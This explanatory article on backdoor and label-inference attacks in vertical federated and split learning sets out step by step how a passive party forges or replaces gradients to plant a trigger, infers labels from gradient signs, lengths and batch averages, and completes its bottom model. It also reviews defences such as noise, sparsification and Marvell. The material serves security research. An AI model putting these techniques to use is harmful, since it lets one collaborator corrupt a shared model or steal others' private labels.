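# Backdoor attacks and defences in federated and split learning with partitioned features

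## Training one model on features held by different parties

Vertical federated learning (VFL) lets several organisations train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its data on its own computers. The organisations hold records about the same people or objects, but each holds different features, like different columns of one table. Usually only one of them holds the labels, the answers that the model should learn to predict. When the model is a neural network, the organisations cut it into parts and each runs its own part, which is called split learning. Every participant influences what the model learns, so a dishonest one can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the finished model give a chosen answer whenever a chosen signal appears. In what they believed to be the first systematic study of the problem, *Backdoor attacks and defenses in feature-partitioned collaborative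 learning*, Liu, Yi and Chen (2020) showed that even a participant without access to the labels can do this.

*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that wants to predict how risky an applicant is to insure. The insurer has labels for its existing customers but lacks informative features. A maker of wearable devices has data on people's activity, and a clinic has their health records, but privacy law stops the three from pooling raw data. The insurer is the active party, which holds the labels, defines the task and runs the part of the network that makes the prediction. The wearable firm and the clinic are passive parties, which contribute features and see no labels. Before training, the three negotiate payment, the design of the networks, and a commitment to take part in both training and later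 use of the model. The insurer does not have to tell the others what the model predicts.

### How the parties train and use the model

The parties first work out which people they have in common. They normally use private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that finds the identifiers present in every party's records and discloses nothing about the others. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) point out in their survey, *Vertical Federated Learning*, that the participants do learn who is in the overlap. The overlap tends to be small, especially with many parties, and ordinary VFL can learn only from people in it for whom the active party has a label.

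Some notation is needed from here on. Number the parties $k = 1, \dots, K$, with the active party last, so that in the example the wearable firm is party 1, the clinic party 2 and the insurer party 3. Write $x_{i,k}$ for the features that party $k$ holds about person $i$, and $y_i$ for that person's label. Each party runs a bottom model $G_k$, a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta_k$, on its own features. The result is an embedding, a vector of numbers with no obvious meaning to a human reader:

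$$h_{i,k} = G_k(x_{i,k};\, \theta_k)$$

In the forward pass the insurer picks a small batch $B$ of people and sends their identifiers to the other parties, which compute the embeddings and send them back. The insurer joins the embeddings end to end, an operation written $\oplus$, and feeds the long vector to its top model $F$, which has parameters $\psi$ and produces the prediction:

$$\hat{y}_i = F(h_{i,1} \oplus h_{i,2} \oplus h_{i,3};\, \psi)$$

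When the parties' embeddings are concatenated, each party fills its own fixed positions in the top model's input. For tabular data, Zhao and colleagues give each party an embedding of 100 numbers, so with two parties, each controls half of the 200 positions. Some systems add the embeddings together instead, which requires vectors of equal length.

The insurer then measures the error with a loss function $\ell$, averaged over the batch:

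$$L = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \ell(\hat{y}_i, y_i)$$

The backward pass turns this error into corrections. The insurer adjusts $\psi$ so as to lower $L$, and for each embedding it computes the gradient

$$g_{i,k} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{i,k}}$$

This is a vector as long as the embedding. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if the corresponding number in the embedding rose slightly. The insurer sends $g_{i,1}$ to the wearable firm and $g_{i,2}$ to the clinic. By the chain rule of calculus, each can then work out how to change its own parameters:

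$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_k} = \sum_{i \in B} g_{i,k}\,\frac{\partial h_{i,k}}{\partial \theta_k}, \qquad \theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_k}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The update makes the clinic's bottom model better at extracting what the insurer's task needs, although the clinic never sees a label. The gradient does depend on the label, however, and a curious passive party can exploit that. The parties repeat the cycle until the loss stops falling or they reach an agreed number of passes through the data.

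The trained model makes predictions with the same forward pass used in training, but without the corrections. When someone applies for insurance, the insurer sends the applicant's identifier to both partners, they compute and return embeddings for that applicant, and the top model uses these to make a prediction. No party has the complete model, so none can run it alone.

Each party in this protocol has different information, which determines what an attacker or a defender can do. The table follows Zhao and colleagues' description of the two roles in a system that sends embeddings and gradients unencrypted.

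| | Insurer (active party) | Wearable firm or clinic (passive party) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw features | Sees only its own, if it has any | Sees and can alter only its own |
| Labels and task | Sees and controls both | Sees neither |
| Embeddings | Sees those of all parties; can store, alter or reject them | Sees only its own; can send any vector it likes |
| Gradients | Computes all of them; can alter them before sending | Receives only those for its own embeddings; can alter them before using them |
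| Bottom models | Controls only its own | Controls only its own |
| Top model and predictions | Sees and controls both | Has no access |

Two entries matter most for security. The insurer cannot check an embedding against the raw data behind it, because the arrangement exists to keep those data from the insurer. It therefore cannot tell directly whether the wearable firm ran its bottom model honestly or made up a vector. The wearable firm does not know what its vectors are used for.

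### Variants of the arrangement

The survey by Liu and colleagues sorts feature-partitioned training by two properties of the active party, one of which is whether it has its own features. If the insurer has none, it acts only as a coordinator, which is why some papers call it the server and the passive parties clients. Everything the top model receives then comes from the passive parties. If the insurer has its own features, it has at least one embedding it can trust.

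The other property is whether the top model learns. The survey calls the design splitVFL when the top model is a neural network with trainable parameters, and aggVFL when it is a fixed formula, such as one that combines the parties' outputs and converts the result into probabilities. An attacker's numbers reach the prediction almost directly through a fixed formula, whereas a trainable top model can learn to give one party's embedding more weight than another's. This flexibility helps honest training, but a backdoor attacker exploits it to try to make the top model learn that one pattern in one party's embedding outweighs everything else. The original experiments for the nine attacks that Zhao and colleagues compare used top models of one to four layers.

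The term "split learning" also covers training in which one party holds all the features of a sample. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic form in which a client runs the early layers of a network and a server runs the rest, often because the client's device is too weak to run the whole network. In a U-shaped version, the server returns its output to the client, which computes the final layers so that the prediction stays with the client. Several hospitals can use either version to train on different patients described by the same kinds of data. Shabbir and colleagues call this horizontal split learning, and a single hospital supplies all the server's input for any one patient. Several parties supply parts of the same sample only in vertical split learning, for example when a bank and an online shop have customers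 in common. Papers do not always distinguish the two forms. *ProtoGuard-SL* (2026), for instance, lists attacks designed for the vertical form under the general heading of backdoors against split learning. A result about one form may not hold for the other, because a horizontal client often has the labels for its own samples and a vertical passive party does not.

Bottom models can be decision trees or regressions instead of neural networks, and much of the documented use is of that kind. Liu and colleagues, several of whom worked at the Chinese bank WeBank, report that the bank combined its customers' credit data with invoice information from partner companies to model lending risk. *An Efficient and Robust System for Vertically Federated Random Forest* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a tree-based system designed for lenders that want to use outside data on applicants without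 copying it.

Health examples are smaller. *Privacy-preserving dataset combination and Lasso regression for healthcare predictions* considers the Erasmus MC hospital and the insurer Achmea, whose records on people in Rotterdam could together show which habits contribute to heart failure. Its test used synthetic data, two sets of 5,000 records with 30 features in all, and trained a regression in under an hour. *VALORIS*, a method for logistic regression on vertically partitioned data, analysed real records of children with chronic kidney disease from the Necker-Enfants Malades Hospital.

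These forests and regressions do not exchange learned embeddings as described above, so the attacks on neural VFL do not apply to them without further work. It is unclear how widely neural VFL is used. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that commercial projects had grown significantly, but Wu, Qin and colleagues, whose 2025 survey *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* also has a WeBank co-author, judged that real-world deployment "remains limited".

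### What a backdoor is and how researchers measure it

*On Provable Backdoor Defense in Collaborative Learning* (2021) describes a backdoor as a combination of an attack on training and an attack on inference. Suppose the wearable firm wants the insurer to accept certain people it would otherwise refuse. During training, the firm adds a particular pattern to some of its contributions so that the top model learns to associate the pattern with low risk. The model otherwise performs as expected, including in the insurer's tests. When one of these people later applies, the firm sends an embedding that contains the pattern, and the model predicts low risk regardless of the clinic's data.

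The pattern is the trigger, and the class that the attacker wants the model to predict, here "low risk", is the target class, written $t$. The attacker can place a trigger in its input data, for example as an odd combination of values in an activity record, and let the bottom model carry the effect forward. It can also skip the bottom model and write the trigger into the embedding. An embedding trigger has fewer constraints, since a pixel or a step count must stay within a plausible range and an embedding has no such natural limits. If party $a$ is the attacker and $\tilde{h}_{i,a}$ is its embedding with the trigger, the backdoor works on person $i$ when

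$$F(h_{i,1} \oplus \cdots \oplus \tilde{h}_{i,a} \oplus \cdots \oplus h_{i,K};\, \psi) = t$$

With the ordinary embedding $h_{i,a}$ in the same place, the model should predict as well as it would have without an attack. The attacker also needs the active party to notice nothing unusual in the embeddings it receives during or after training.

Liu and colleagues express the attacker's aim as a loss with two parts, which the parameters $\Theta$ of the whole system should minimise:

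$$\min_{\Theta}\; \frac{1}{N_{\text{cln}}}\sum_{i \in D_{\text{cln}}} \ell(\hat{y}_i, y_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{N_{\text{poi}}}\sum_{i \in D_{\text{poi}}} \ell(\hat{y}_i, t)$$

The first sum runs over the $N_{\text{cln}}$ clean samples and rewards correct answers. The second runs over the $N_{\text{poi}}$ poisoned samples, those with the trigger, and rewards the answer $t$. (The survey also applies the word "backdoor" to untargeted attacks that only damage the model's performance. The usage here is narrower and always involves a target class.)

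An attacker who owns a whole dataset can produce the second sum simply by stamping the trigger on samples of every kind and changing their labels to $t$. A passive party in VFL cannot change the labels, because the insurer computes the loss and takes every $y_i$ from its own files. None of the wearable firm's messages carry labels. Attacks by passive parties therefore leave the labels unchanged and must produce the second sum indirectly.

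The attacker usually puts the trigger on people who belong to the target class. Their labels are already $y_i = t$, so the insurer's honest training rewards associating the trigger with $t$. The top model can classify these people correctly from either their genuine features or the trigger, and the attack depends on the model learning to rely on the trigger. But the attacker has to know who these people are, and the protocol doesn't give it that information. Zhao and colleagues find that every attack they compare needs the attacker to know or infer some training samples of the target class. The weak point of many published attacks is how the attacker could get this knowledge.

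One of three measures that recur in the experiments is the poisoning rate, the share of training samples that the attacker manipulates. Unlike attacks with false labels, attacks that leave labels unchanged are limited by the size of the target class. If 4% of the insurer's customers belong to that class and the attacker marks only those, the poisoning rate cannot exceed 4%.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test samples that the model assigns to the target class. Papers differ on which samples they count. Some leave out samples that belong to the target class anyway, since predicting $t$ for them proves nothing. Zhao and colleagues keep them, but compute the rate separately for each true class and average over the $C$ classes, so that a very common class does not dominate:

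$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{i \in D_c}\mathbf{1}\left[F(\cdots \oplus \tilde{h}_{i,a} \oplus \cdots) = t\right]$$

Here $D_c$ is the set of test samples whose true class is $c$, and the bracketed term is 1 when the model predicts $t$ and 0 otherwise. Under this formula, a trigger that changes no prediction still has an ASR of exactly $1/C$ when averaged over every possible target class. That is 50% for two classes and about 5.6% for eighteen, so an ASR that indicates a working attack on one dataset can occur on another when the trigger has no effect.

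Main-task accuracy measures performance on unmodified test samples. Most papers report the share of correct predictions, which can be misleadingly high when one class is rare. If 95% of applicants are ordinary risks and 5% are high risks, a model that labels everyone ordinary is right 95% of the time but useless to an insurer. Zhao and colleagues instead report macro-F1 under the name of main-task accuracy. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. A class's F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of samples assigned to the class that belong there) and recall (the share of the class's samples that the model finds). The model that labels everyone ordinary has an F1 score of about 0.97 on the ordinary class and 0 on the high-risk class, so its macro-F1 is about 0.49. Zhao and colleagues' figures look low compared with those in earlier papers partly because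 macro-F1 is a stricter measure.

### Why learning across samples poses a different problem

Most research on backdoors in federated learning concerns horizontal federated learning, in which participants hold the same features for different samples. The standard example is Google's use of mobile phones to train a model that predicts the next word. Each phone trains a copy of the entire model on its own data and sends the updated parameters, or the changes to them, to a server. The server averages what it receives from many phones and sends the result back for another round.

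Unlike the wearable firm, a malicious phone holds a complete model and can falsify the labels on its data. But the server averages its update with many others, and because all the updates have the same form, the server can compare them and discard one that stands out. Losing one phone's data does little harm to the model. After training, each participant runs its own copy of the model without the attacker's involvement. To exploit a backdoor in someone else's copy, the attacker must find another way to get its trigger into that person's input.

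An attacker in VFL supplies the same positions of the top model's input for every training sample and every prediction, and it can use the trigger for one applicant and not the next. What it sends is not diluted by averaging over participants, but its share of the input falls as more parties join, from half with two parties to one sixteenth with sixteen if all have equal weight.

The defender's position also differs, in some ways for the better. VFL usually joins a handful of organisations under a negotiated agreement, often from different industries and so with more reason to cooperate than to compete. Each partner is known and has something to lose by cheating, unlike one phone among millions. The insurer also sees all the embeddings for each person, while the attacker sees only its own. The insurer can therefore check whether the wearable firm's embedding for an applicant is consistent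 with the clinic's, which Zhao and colleagues regard as the defender's main structural advantage. The comparison cannot be exact, because the parties collaborate precisely because their features differ, and embeddings from an honest clinic and an honest wearable firm will sometimes conflict.

The insurer cannot easily expel a partner it suspects. The top model is trained to take an embedding in every position, and Zhao and colleagues argue that removing one party typically means rebuilding the whole system from scratch. They conclude that in VFL neutralising a backdoor matters more than detecting it. Liu and colleagues describe several methods that use the jointly trained model as a teacher for a smaller model, which the active party then runs alone on its own features. A trigger in the wearable firm's embedding could not reach this smaller model. But the active party needs useful features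 of its own, and the smaller model cannot use the partners' data on new applicants.

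## 2020: The first backdoor, made by replacing gradients

By 2020 several research groups had planted backdoors in horizontal federated learning, but it was unclear whether a passive party in VFL could do the same. Liu and two colleagues at WeBank studied this question in a short workshop paper at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning.

An active party could plant a backdoor very easily. The insurer would compute the loss on the triggered samples using the target class instead of the true label, send out the resulting gradients, and otherwise follow the protocol. Liu and colleagues therefore focused on attacks by a passive party, which they also thought more likely in practice, and treated the active party as the defender. Their attacker controls one or more passive parties and can do only what a passive party can do.

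### How the gradient gives away the label

The simplest system in the paper has a fixed top model. Each embedding contains one number per class, and the active party adds the embeddings together:

$$H_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} h_{i,k}$$

The softmax function converts these sums into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of class $j$ is

$$S_{i,j} = \frac{e^{H_{i,j}}}{\sum_m e^{H_{i,m}}}$$

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class $y_i$. With the softmax written out, it becomes

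$$\ell_i = -\log S_{i,y_i} = -H_{i,y_i} + \log \sum_m e^{H_{i,m}}$$

Now differentiate with respect to one of the sums, $H_{i,j}$. The logarithm on the right contributes $S_{i,j}$ for every class. The term $-H_{i,y_i}$ contributes $-1$ when $j$ is the true class and nothing otherwise. Hence

$$\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial H_{i,j}} = \begin{cases} S_{i,j} & \text{if } j \neq y_i \\ S_{i,j} - 1 & \text{if } j = y_i \end{cases}$$

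Because $H_i$ is a plain sum, a small change in any party's embedding changes $H_i$ by the same amount, so every party receives this vector as its gradient. Softmax probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the entry for the true class is negative and all the others are positive. Averaging over the batch divides the vector by the batch size, which doesn't change these signs.

Suppose there are three classes, the model gives an applicant the probabilities (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), and the true class is 2. The gradient is (0.2, 0.5 − 1, 0.3), or (0.2, −0.5, 0.3). The wearable firm can tell that the label is 2 because the second entry is negative, without knowing the probabilities or anything about the clinic's data. This works just as well when the model is wrong. If the true class were 1, the gradient would be (−0.8, 0.5, 0.3).

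A few months earlier, *iDLG* (2020) had used the sign rule to extract labels with 100% accuracy from the gradients that participants share in ordinary collaborative training. The leak matters more in VFL because the passive parties are not supposed to see the labels. However, the firm learns only that the insurer sorts people into three groups and who is in each. It needs some outside knowledge to work out that group 3, say, means "low risk".

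Anyone who can read this gradient can also change it to match another label. To make a class-2 applicant count as class 3, the firm adds 1 to the negative entry and subtracts 1 from the third, which turns (0.2, −0.5, 0.3) into (0.2, 0.5, −0.7). The insurer would have sent this same gradient if the applicant's label had been 3. The firm then trains its bottom model on the forged gradient, without changing the labels in the insurer's files.

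The insurer can block this particular trick by putting a trainable layer into the top model. Take the simplest case, in which the top model multiplies party $k$'s embedding by a matrix of weights $W_k$ before the softmax. The party then receives

$$g_{i,k} = W_k^{\top}(S_i - e_{y_i})$$

where $e_{y_i}$ is a vector with a 1 in the position of the true class and zeros elsewhere. Each entry is now a mixture of all the class terms, in proportions that only the insurer knows, and the minus sign no longer points to the label. (Researchers found other ways to infer labels in 2021 and 2022.) Liu and colleagues wanted an attack that would survive this change.

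### Replacing the gradient

Their solution avoids label inference and only requires the attacker to know one training sample that belongs to the target class. They argue that one label is usually not too difficult to get in practice, which is plausible in some cases. For example, an employee of the wearable firm who is also the insurer's customer may know their own risk class. Zhao and colleagues reject the assumption because a passive party may not even know what the classes mean.

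During training, the attacker waits until the known sample appears in a batch and stores the gradient that comes back for it, $g_{\text{rec}}$. Whenever a sample with the trigger appears, the attacker throws away the gradient it receives for that sample and uses the stored one, multiplied by an amplification factor $\gamma$. The triggered sample's contribution to the update of the attacker's bottom model is then

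$$\gamma\, g_{\text{rec}}\, \frac{\partial h_{i,a}}{\partial \theta_a} \quad \text{instead of} \quad g_{i,a}\, \frac{\partial h_{i,a}}{\partial \theta_a}$$

The attacker trains honestly on all other samples. The stored gradient contains the correction that makes the known sample look more like its class. When the attacker applies this gradient to triggered inputs, the bottom model learns to produce embeddings for them that also look like the target class. The attacker doesn't have to understand the gradient, so the method does not depend on being able to read its signs.

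Amplification compensates for two weaknesses. Triggered samples are rare, so the honest updates from other samples can outweigh theirs, and the stored gradient shrinks as training succeeds. Once the model gives the known sample a probability of 0.98 for its true class, the third of three, and 0.01 for each of the others, the gradient is only (0.01, 0.01, −0.02). A factor of 10 raises it to (0.1, 0.1, −0.2). When Liu, Zou and colleagues (2021) repeated the attack in an encrypted system, in *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning*, they found that with too large a factor the backdoor worked but the main task failed.

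With a fixed top model, the finished backdoor sits entirely in the attacker's bottom model. The honest parties still receive true gradients for the triggered samples, and these push the prediction back towards the true class. But the honest parties cannot see a trigger in someone else's features, so they have little way of knowing which samples need the correction. The fixed design is an easy test for the attack, though, because an attacker whose outputs go straight into a sum could also get the target prediction without tampering with training, by submitting a large number in the target class's position.

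A trainable top model can undo the attack because it trains on the poisoned embedding of each triggered sample together with that sample's true label. If most triggered samples are pictures of animals, for example, the top model can learn to associate the poisoned embedding with animals. To prevent this, the attacker sends a random vector in place of the real embedding for every triggered sample during training, while still training its bottom model on the stored gradient. The attacker sends the real embedding only at prediction time, when it should be close enough to the embeddings of the target class for the top model to classify it as that class.

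In the experiments, the random vectors were Gaussian noise with a variance of 10⁻⁶, or a standard deviation of 0.001, so the attacker was sending values very close to zero. It in effect withheld its features for these samples and left the top model to classify them from the other party's data. An active party that inspected the embeddings would probably notice the near-zero vectors, but the paper does not test this.

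### The experiments on MNIST and NUS-WIDE

The test system had three parties. A and B were passive parties with different features, and C held the labels but no features. B was the attacker. The bottom models each had only an input layer and an output layer.

MNIST is a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Party A received the top 14 rows of every image and party B the bottom 14. Liu and colleagues randomly picked 600 of the 60,000 training images and 100 of the 10,000 test images, a poisoning rate of 1%, and turned four pixels white near the lower right corner, in B's half. They do not say which digit was the target.

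NUS-WIDE is a collection of web images with text tags, and its features divide more naturally. Party A had 634 image features and party B had 1,000 text features, and the task was to classify each item into one of five classes. The trigger was a last text feature equal to 1, which some items already had, so the attacker altered no data. Most of these items were animals, and the attacker wanted the model to classify them as buildings.

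| Class | Triggered / all training samples | Triggered / all test samples |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings (target class) | 3 / 6,173 | 0 / 4,213 |
| Grass | 8 / 5,981 | 8 / 4,082 |
| Animal | 125 / 12,679 | 81 / 8,296 |
| Water | 11 / 12,202 | 4 / 8,172 |
| Person | 5 / 22,965 | 9 / 15,237 |
| Total | 152 / 60,000 | 102 / 40,000 |

With a fixed top model, the attack worked on both datasets. Over a reasonable range of amplification factors, the model stayed highly accurate on ordinary test samples and gave the attacker's answer on triggered ones. On NUS-WIDE, the average score for "buildings" among triggered samples rose far above that of any other class, although almost none of them were buildings. A factor of 10 gave good results on both tasks, and Liu and colleagues used it in all later experiments.

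These counts also explain why a validation set, data that the active party holds back to check the model, does not reveal the backdoor. If the attack turned all 102 triggered test samples of NUS-WIDE from right to wrong, accuracy over the 40,000 test samples would fall by about a quarter of a percentage point, too little to notice. On MNIST the largest possible fall is one point. An attacker with an artificial trigger can also leave it out whenever it suspects a test.

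The experiment showed that a party without labels can plant a backdoor, but not how dangerous the attack is. The paper reports the backdoor's success only as curves in plots, with no table of attack success rates for later work to compare against. It does not specify whether the curves are for triggered samples from the training set or the test set, and success on samples the attacker had trained on would be much weaker evidence. The networks were also tiny, and only one honest party had features.

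Gradient replacement did less well in an independent retest by Xuan, Chen and colleagues (2023). *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* reports tests with two parties, larger networks and a poisoning rate of 1%. The attack success rate was 98.93% on images of breast tissue, but 44.07% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 19.21% on the larger photographs of ImageNet, and 51.98% on IMDB film reviews. The reviews fall into two classes, so a trigger with no effect might score about the same, depending on which samples the researchers counted. The attack also reduced main-task accuracy by roughly 3.5 to 6.6 percentage points across the four datasets.

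Xuan and colleagues blame the attack's dependence on a single stored gradient, which makes the result vary with the sample the attacker happens to know, and its neglect of the other parties' features. They were introducing a rival attack and had less reason to tune this one, but their explanation fits how it works. With 60,000 samples in batches of 64, a single known sample appears about once every 938 batches. In between, the attacker has to reuse that sample's gradient for every triggered sample, whatever features the other parties hold for it.

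### The first defences

Liu and colleagues tested three measures that the active party can take without seeing anyone's data. The first was a trainable top model, in which Party C concatenated the embeddings and passed them through a layer of 32 nodes before the output. Even with random embeddings in training, the attack now failed on MNIST, but it still succeeded on NUS-WIDE. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference, and the two tests differ in too many ways (the type of data, the trigger, the poisoning rate, the mix of classes) to infer the cause. The extra layer raised main-task accuracy from 95.7% to 97.1% on MNIST and from 88.5% to 88.7% on NUS-WIDE. In their 2022 survey, Liu and colleagues list a later version of the attack, called the "label replacement backdoor", only for systems with a fixed top model.

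The paper tested the remaining measures on NUS-WIDE, where the trainable layer had not been enough. The first added random noise to the gradients before sending them to the passive parties. This borrows from differential privacy, a formal method for limiting what a computation discloses about any single record, but the paper reports only the variance of the noise and no privacy guarantee. Over 20 repetitions, noise with a variance above 0.05 clearly weakened the backdoor but also lowered main-task accuracy. A variance of 0.05 is a standard deviation of about 0.22, which is larger than the first entry of the example gradient (0.2, −0.5, 0.3) and more than ten times the largest entry of the late-training gradient (0.01, 0.01, −0.02). The attacker therefore stores and amplifies a vector that is mostly noise, but the honest parties receive equally noisy corrections. Clipping, which caps the size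 of a gradient, was less effective than noise. This is unsurprising, because the attacker amplifies the gradient on its own computer, where the active party cannot cap it.

The other measure was gradient sparsification, which sets small gradient values to zero and sends only the large ones. The procedure comes from *Deep Gradient Compression* (2017), a method for reducing traffic between computers that train a model together. Each computer immediately sends the values above a threshold and adds up the rest locally until they are large enough to send. In the NUS-WIDE experiment, sparsification weakened the backdoor without hurting main-task accuracy, and Liu and colleagues recommended combining it with a trainable top model.

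It is unclear why this should work in general. In the original method, the leftover values belong to the parameters of a shared model, which are the same parameters in every round. A gradient for an embedding belongs to one person in one batch, and the paper does not explain how the active party can usefully add the remainder to later messages about other people. Sparsification also does little to stop the label leak in a system with summed embeddings. The entries of the softmax gradient add up to zero, so the negative entry, which reveals the label, is as large in magnitude as all the positive ones together. It therefore survives the threshold whenever any entry does. For example, a threshold of 0.25 turns (0.2, −0.5, 0.3) into (0, −0.5, 0.3).

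Liu and colleagues did not reproduce the favourable result when they tested sparsification again in 2021, with a fixed top model and encrypted messages. Backdoor accuracy was high and main-task accuracy was low. On CIFAR images, stronger sparsification suppressed the backdoor, but only with a large loss of main-task accuracy, and noise had the same drawback. They were arguing for a new defence that disguises the labels, but they were also correcting a finding that two of them had published the year before. Zhao and colleagues did not include gradient replacement in their 2026 comparison, but they found that pruning small gradients barely reduced the average success of nine later attacks. Noise reduced it more, but on some datasets it ruined the model's ordinary accuracy.

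## 2021–2022: Inferring the labels, and hiding them as a defence

Gradient replacement needs one sample whose label the attacker already knows. A passive party that could infer labels would not need to start with a known one, and could choose among thousands of target-class samples. Researchers found several ways to infer labels in 2021 and 2022, and some began to treat the backdoor as a consequence of label leakage. They reasoned that a passive party that cannot learn the labels cannot steer chosen samples towards a chosen class, so hiding the labels should stop both label inference and the backdoor. Liu and colleagues designed a defence based on this idea in 2021.

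### Completing the bottom model

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, found that labels leak through both the gradients that the active party sends back and the bottom model that the passive party trains with them. Their direct attack applies the sign rule for a fixed top model to the gradients, and it recovered every training label in all six of their datasets. It cannot infer the labels of new samples, because the passive party receives no gradients for them.

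The bottom model is harder to protect. Training tunes the wearable firm's bottom model to the insurer's classes, and the firm keeps that model on its own computers. The firm can add a few new layers on top and train the result on a handful of people whose risk class it knows, an attack Fu and colleagues call model completion. They suggest that a company could buy these labels from its employees. To make up for having so few labels, they use semi-supervised learning, in which the model also learns from the attacker's unlabelled samples, partly by using its own predictions as provisional labels. The attacker follows the protocol throughout, so the active party has nothing to detect.

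On CIFAR-10, the attacker had half of each image and 40 labels, four per class. The completed model correctly labelled 80.24% of the 50,000 training images and 62.99% of the test images. When Fu and colleagues repeated the procedure with a bottom model of the same design that had not been jointly trained, accuracy on the training images fell to 16.98%. With one label per class, accuracy was 65.54% with the jointly trained bottom model and 11.57% with the other, where guessing would give 10%. Nearly all of the attack's advantage over guessing therefore comes from what the bottom model learned from the active party's gradients.

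An attacker can also increase the top model's reliance on its embedding. If its bottom model learns faster than the others, it offers useful features earlier and the top model gives them more weight. Simply raising the learning rate would make the parameters overshoot, so Fu and colleagues wrote a malicious optimiser that adjusts the speed separately for each parameter. Let $v$ be a running average of the parameter's gradients and $v_{\text{last}}$ its value one step earlier. The optimiser scales the update by

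$$r = 1 + \gamma\,\frac{v}{v_{\text{last}}}$$

with $\gamma = 1$ in the experiments and fixed limits on $r$. If the average stays at 0.02 for two steps, $r$ is 2 and the parameter moves faster. If the average flips from 0.02 to −0.01, the parameter is probably oscillating around a good value, and $r$ falls to 0.5 or to the lower limit.

This raised the share of correctly inferred training labels on CIFAR-10 from 80.24% to 84.84%, but lowered main-task accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. On CINIC-10, a larger collection of small photographs, it raised the share from 72.06% to 78.18% without reducing main-task accuracy. The attack was weaker with more parties. On images of breast tissue, its F1 score stayed above 0.70 with up to eight parties but was about 0.60 with ten.

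Model completion is awkward to use in preparing a backdoor. Fu and colleagues run it after training, when it is too late to poison anything, so a backdoor attacker would have to complete a half-trained model and use the remaining rounds. It also needs a few labels from every class, whereas gradient replacement needs one label from one class. But a backdoor doesn't require accurate labels for every sample, so the attacker can use only the samples that the completed model assigns to the target class with the most confidence. The malicious optimiser may be useful even without label inference, since a top model that relies heavily on one party's embedding should be easier to control through that embedding.

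Fu and colleagues tried four defences that blur or discard part of the gradients, and none worked against model completion. In Liu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, adding noise cut the attack's accuracy from 69.8% to 30.6%, but it also cut main-task accuracy from 81.1% to 51.7%. Later defences such as *LADSG* (2025) try to prevent label inference through both the model and the gradients.

### The length and direction of a gradient

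A trainable top model hides the sign pattern of the softmax gradient, but with only two classes it may still leave the label in plain view. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning*, consider a media platform that shows a company's advertisements. The platform knows what people watch, and only the company knows who bought the product. Let $p$ be the probability of a purchase according to the model, and let $y$ be 1 for a buyer and 0 for anyone else. The platform receives the gradient

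$$g = (p - y)\,\nabla h$$

where $\nabla h$ describes how the top model's score responds to changes in the embedding and does not depend on the label.

The length of $g$ reveals who the buyers are because buyers are rare and hard to predict. Suppose the model gives both a buyer and a non-buyer a 0.1 probability of buying. The factor in front of $\nabla h$ is −0.9 for the buyer and 0.1 for the non-buyer, so if $\nabla h$ is about equally long for both, the buyer's gradient is about nine times as long. Li and colleagues measured the leak by the chance that a randomly chosen buyer has a longer gradient than a randomly chosen non-buyer, which is 0.5 if the length carries no information. On Criteo, a dataset of advertising clicks, this chance was above 0.9 at every point they checked in the first 500 training steps.

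The gradient's direction reveals even more about the label. The factor is negative for buyers and positive for everyone else, and Li and colleagues observed that $\nabla h$ points in broadly the same direction for all samples. Two gradients therefore form an acute angle if they come from the same class and an obtuse angle if they come from different classes. Comparing gradients with one known to come from a buyer separated the classes perfectly at every point checked. Without such a gradient, the platform can still sort its users into two groups and assume that the smaller one contains the buyers. The sign rule only sorts people into unnamed groups, but here the platform can tell which group is which whenever one outcome is known to be rare, as with a disease.

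Li and colleagues protected the labels with noise, applied more selectively than in the 2020 experiments. Equal noise in every direction does not account for the label information in a gradient's direction, or for the different distributions of the two classes' gradients. Their method, Marvell, chooses the noise to minimise what the best possible attacker could learn about the label from a gradient. They reported a better balance between privacy and accuracy than with simpler noise. They did not rely on differential privacy, which hides whether a person contributed to a total, because both parties in split learning know whose gradient is whose. Marvell works only for two classes, and Li and colleagues assumed a curious party that follows the protocol, which a backdoor attacker may not do.

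### Recovering labels from a batch average

All these gradient attacks require a separate gradient for each person. Some VFL systems withhold it with homomorphic encryption, which allows a party to calculate with encrypted numbers without reading them. The wearable firm receives encrypted gradients, computes the update for its own bottom model from them, and sends the result to a trusted third party. The third party decrypts only the average over the whole batch. Liu and colleagues showed in 2021 that the firm can often recover the individual labels from this average. (The journal version of 2022 lists Tianyuan Zou first and has the title *Defending Batch-Level Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*.)

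Their top model is again a softmax over summed embeddings. Let $a_i$ be the $M$ numbers that enter the last layer of the attacker's bottom model for person $i$, and let $u_{i,c}$ be the hidden gradient for that person and class $c$. Apart from division by the batch size, the decrypted gradient for the weights of class $c$ is

$$q_c = \sum_{i \in B} u_{i,c}\, a_i$$

The attacker knows $q_c$ and computed every $a_i$ itself. Each of the $M$ entries of $q_c$ gives one equation, and there is one unknown per person. For example, suppose a batch has two people with $a_1 = (1, 2)$ and $a_2 = (3, 1)$, and the decrypted gradient for class 1 is $(0.3, -0.9)$. The only solution is $u_{1,1} = -0.6$ and $u_{2,1} = 0.3$. By the sign rule, person 1 belongs to class 1 and person 2 does not. The attacker can recover the labels with certainty as long as the vectors $a_i$ are linearly independent, which requires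 a batch no larger than $M$.

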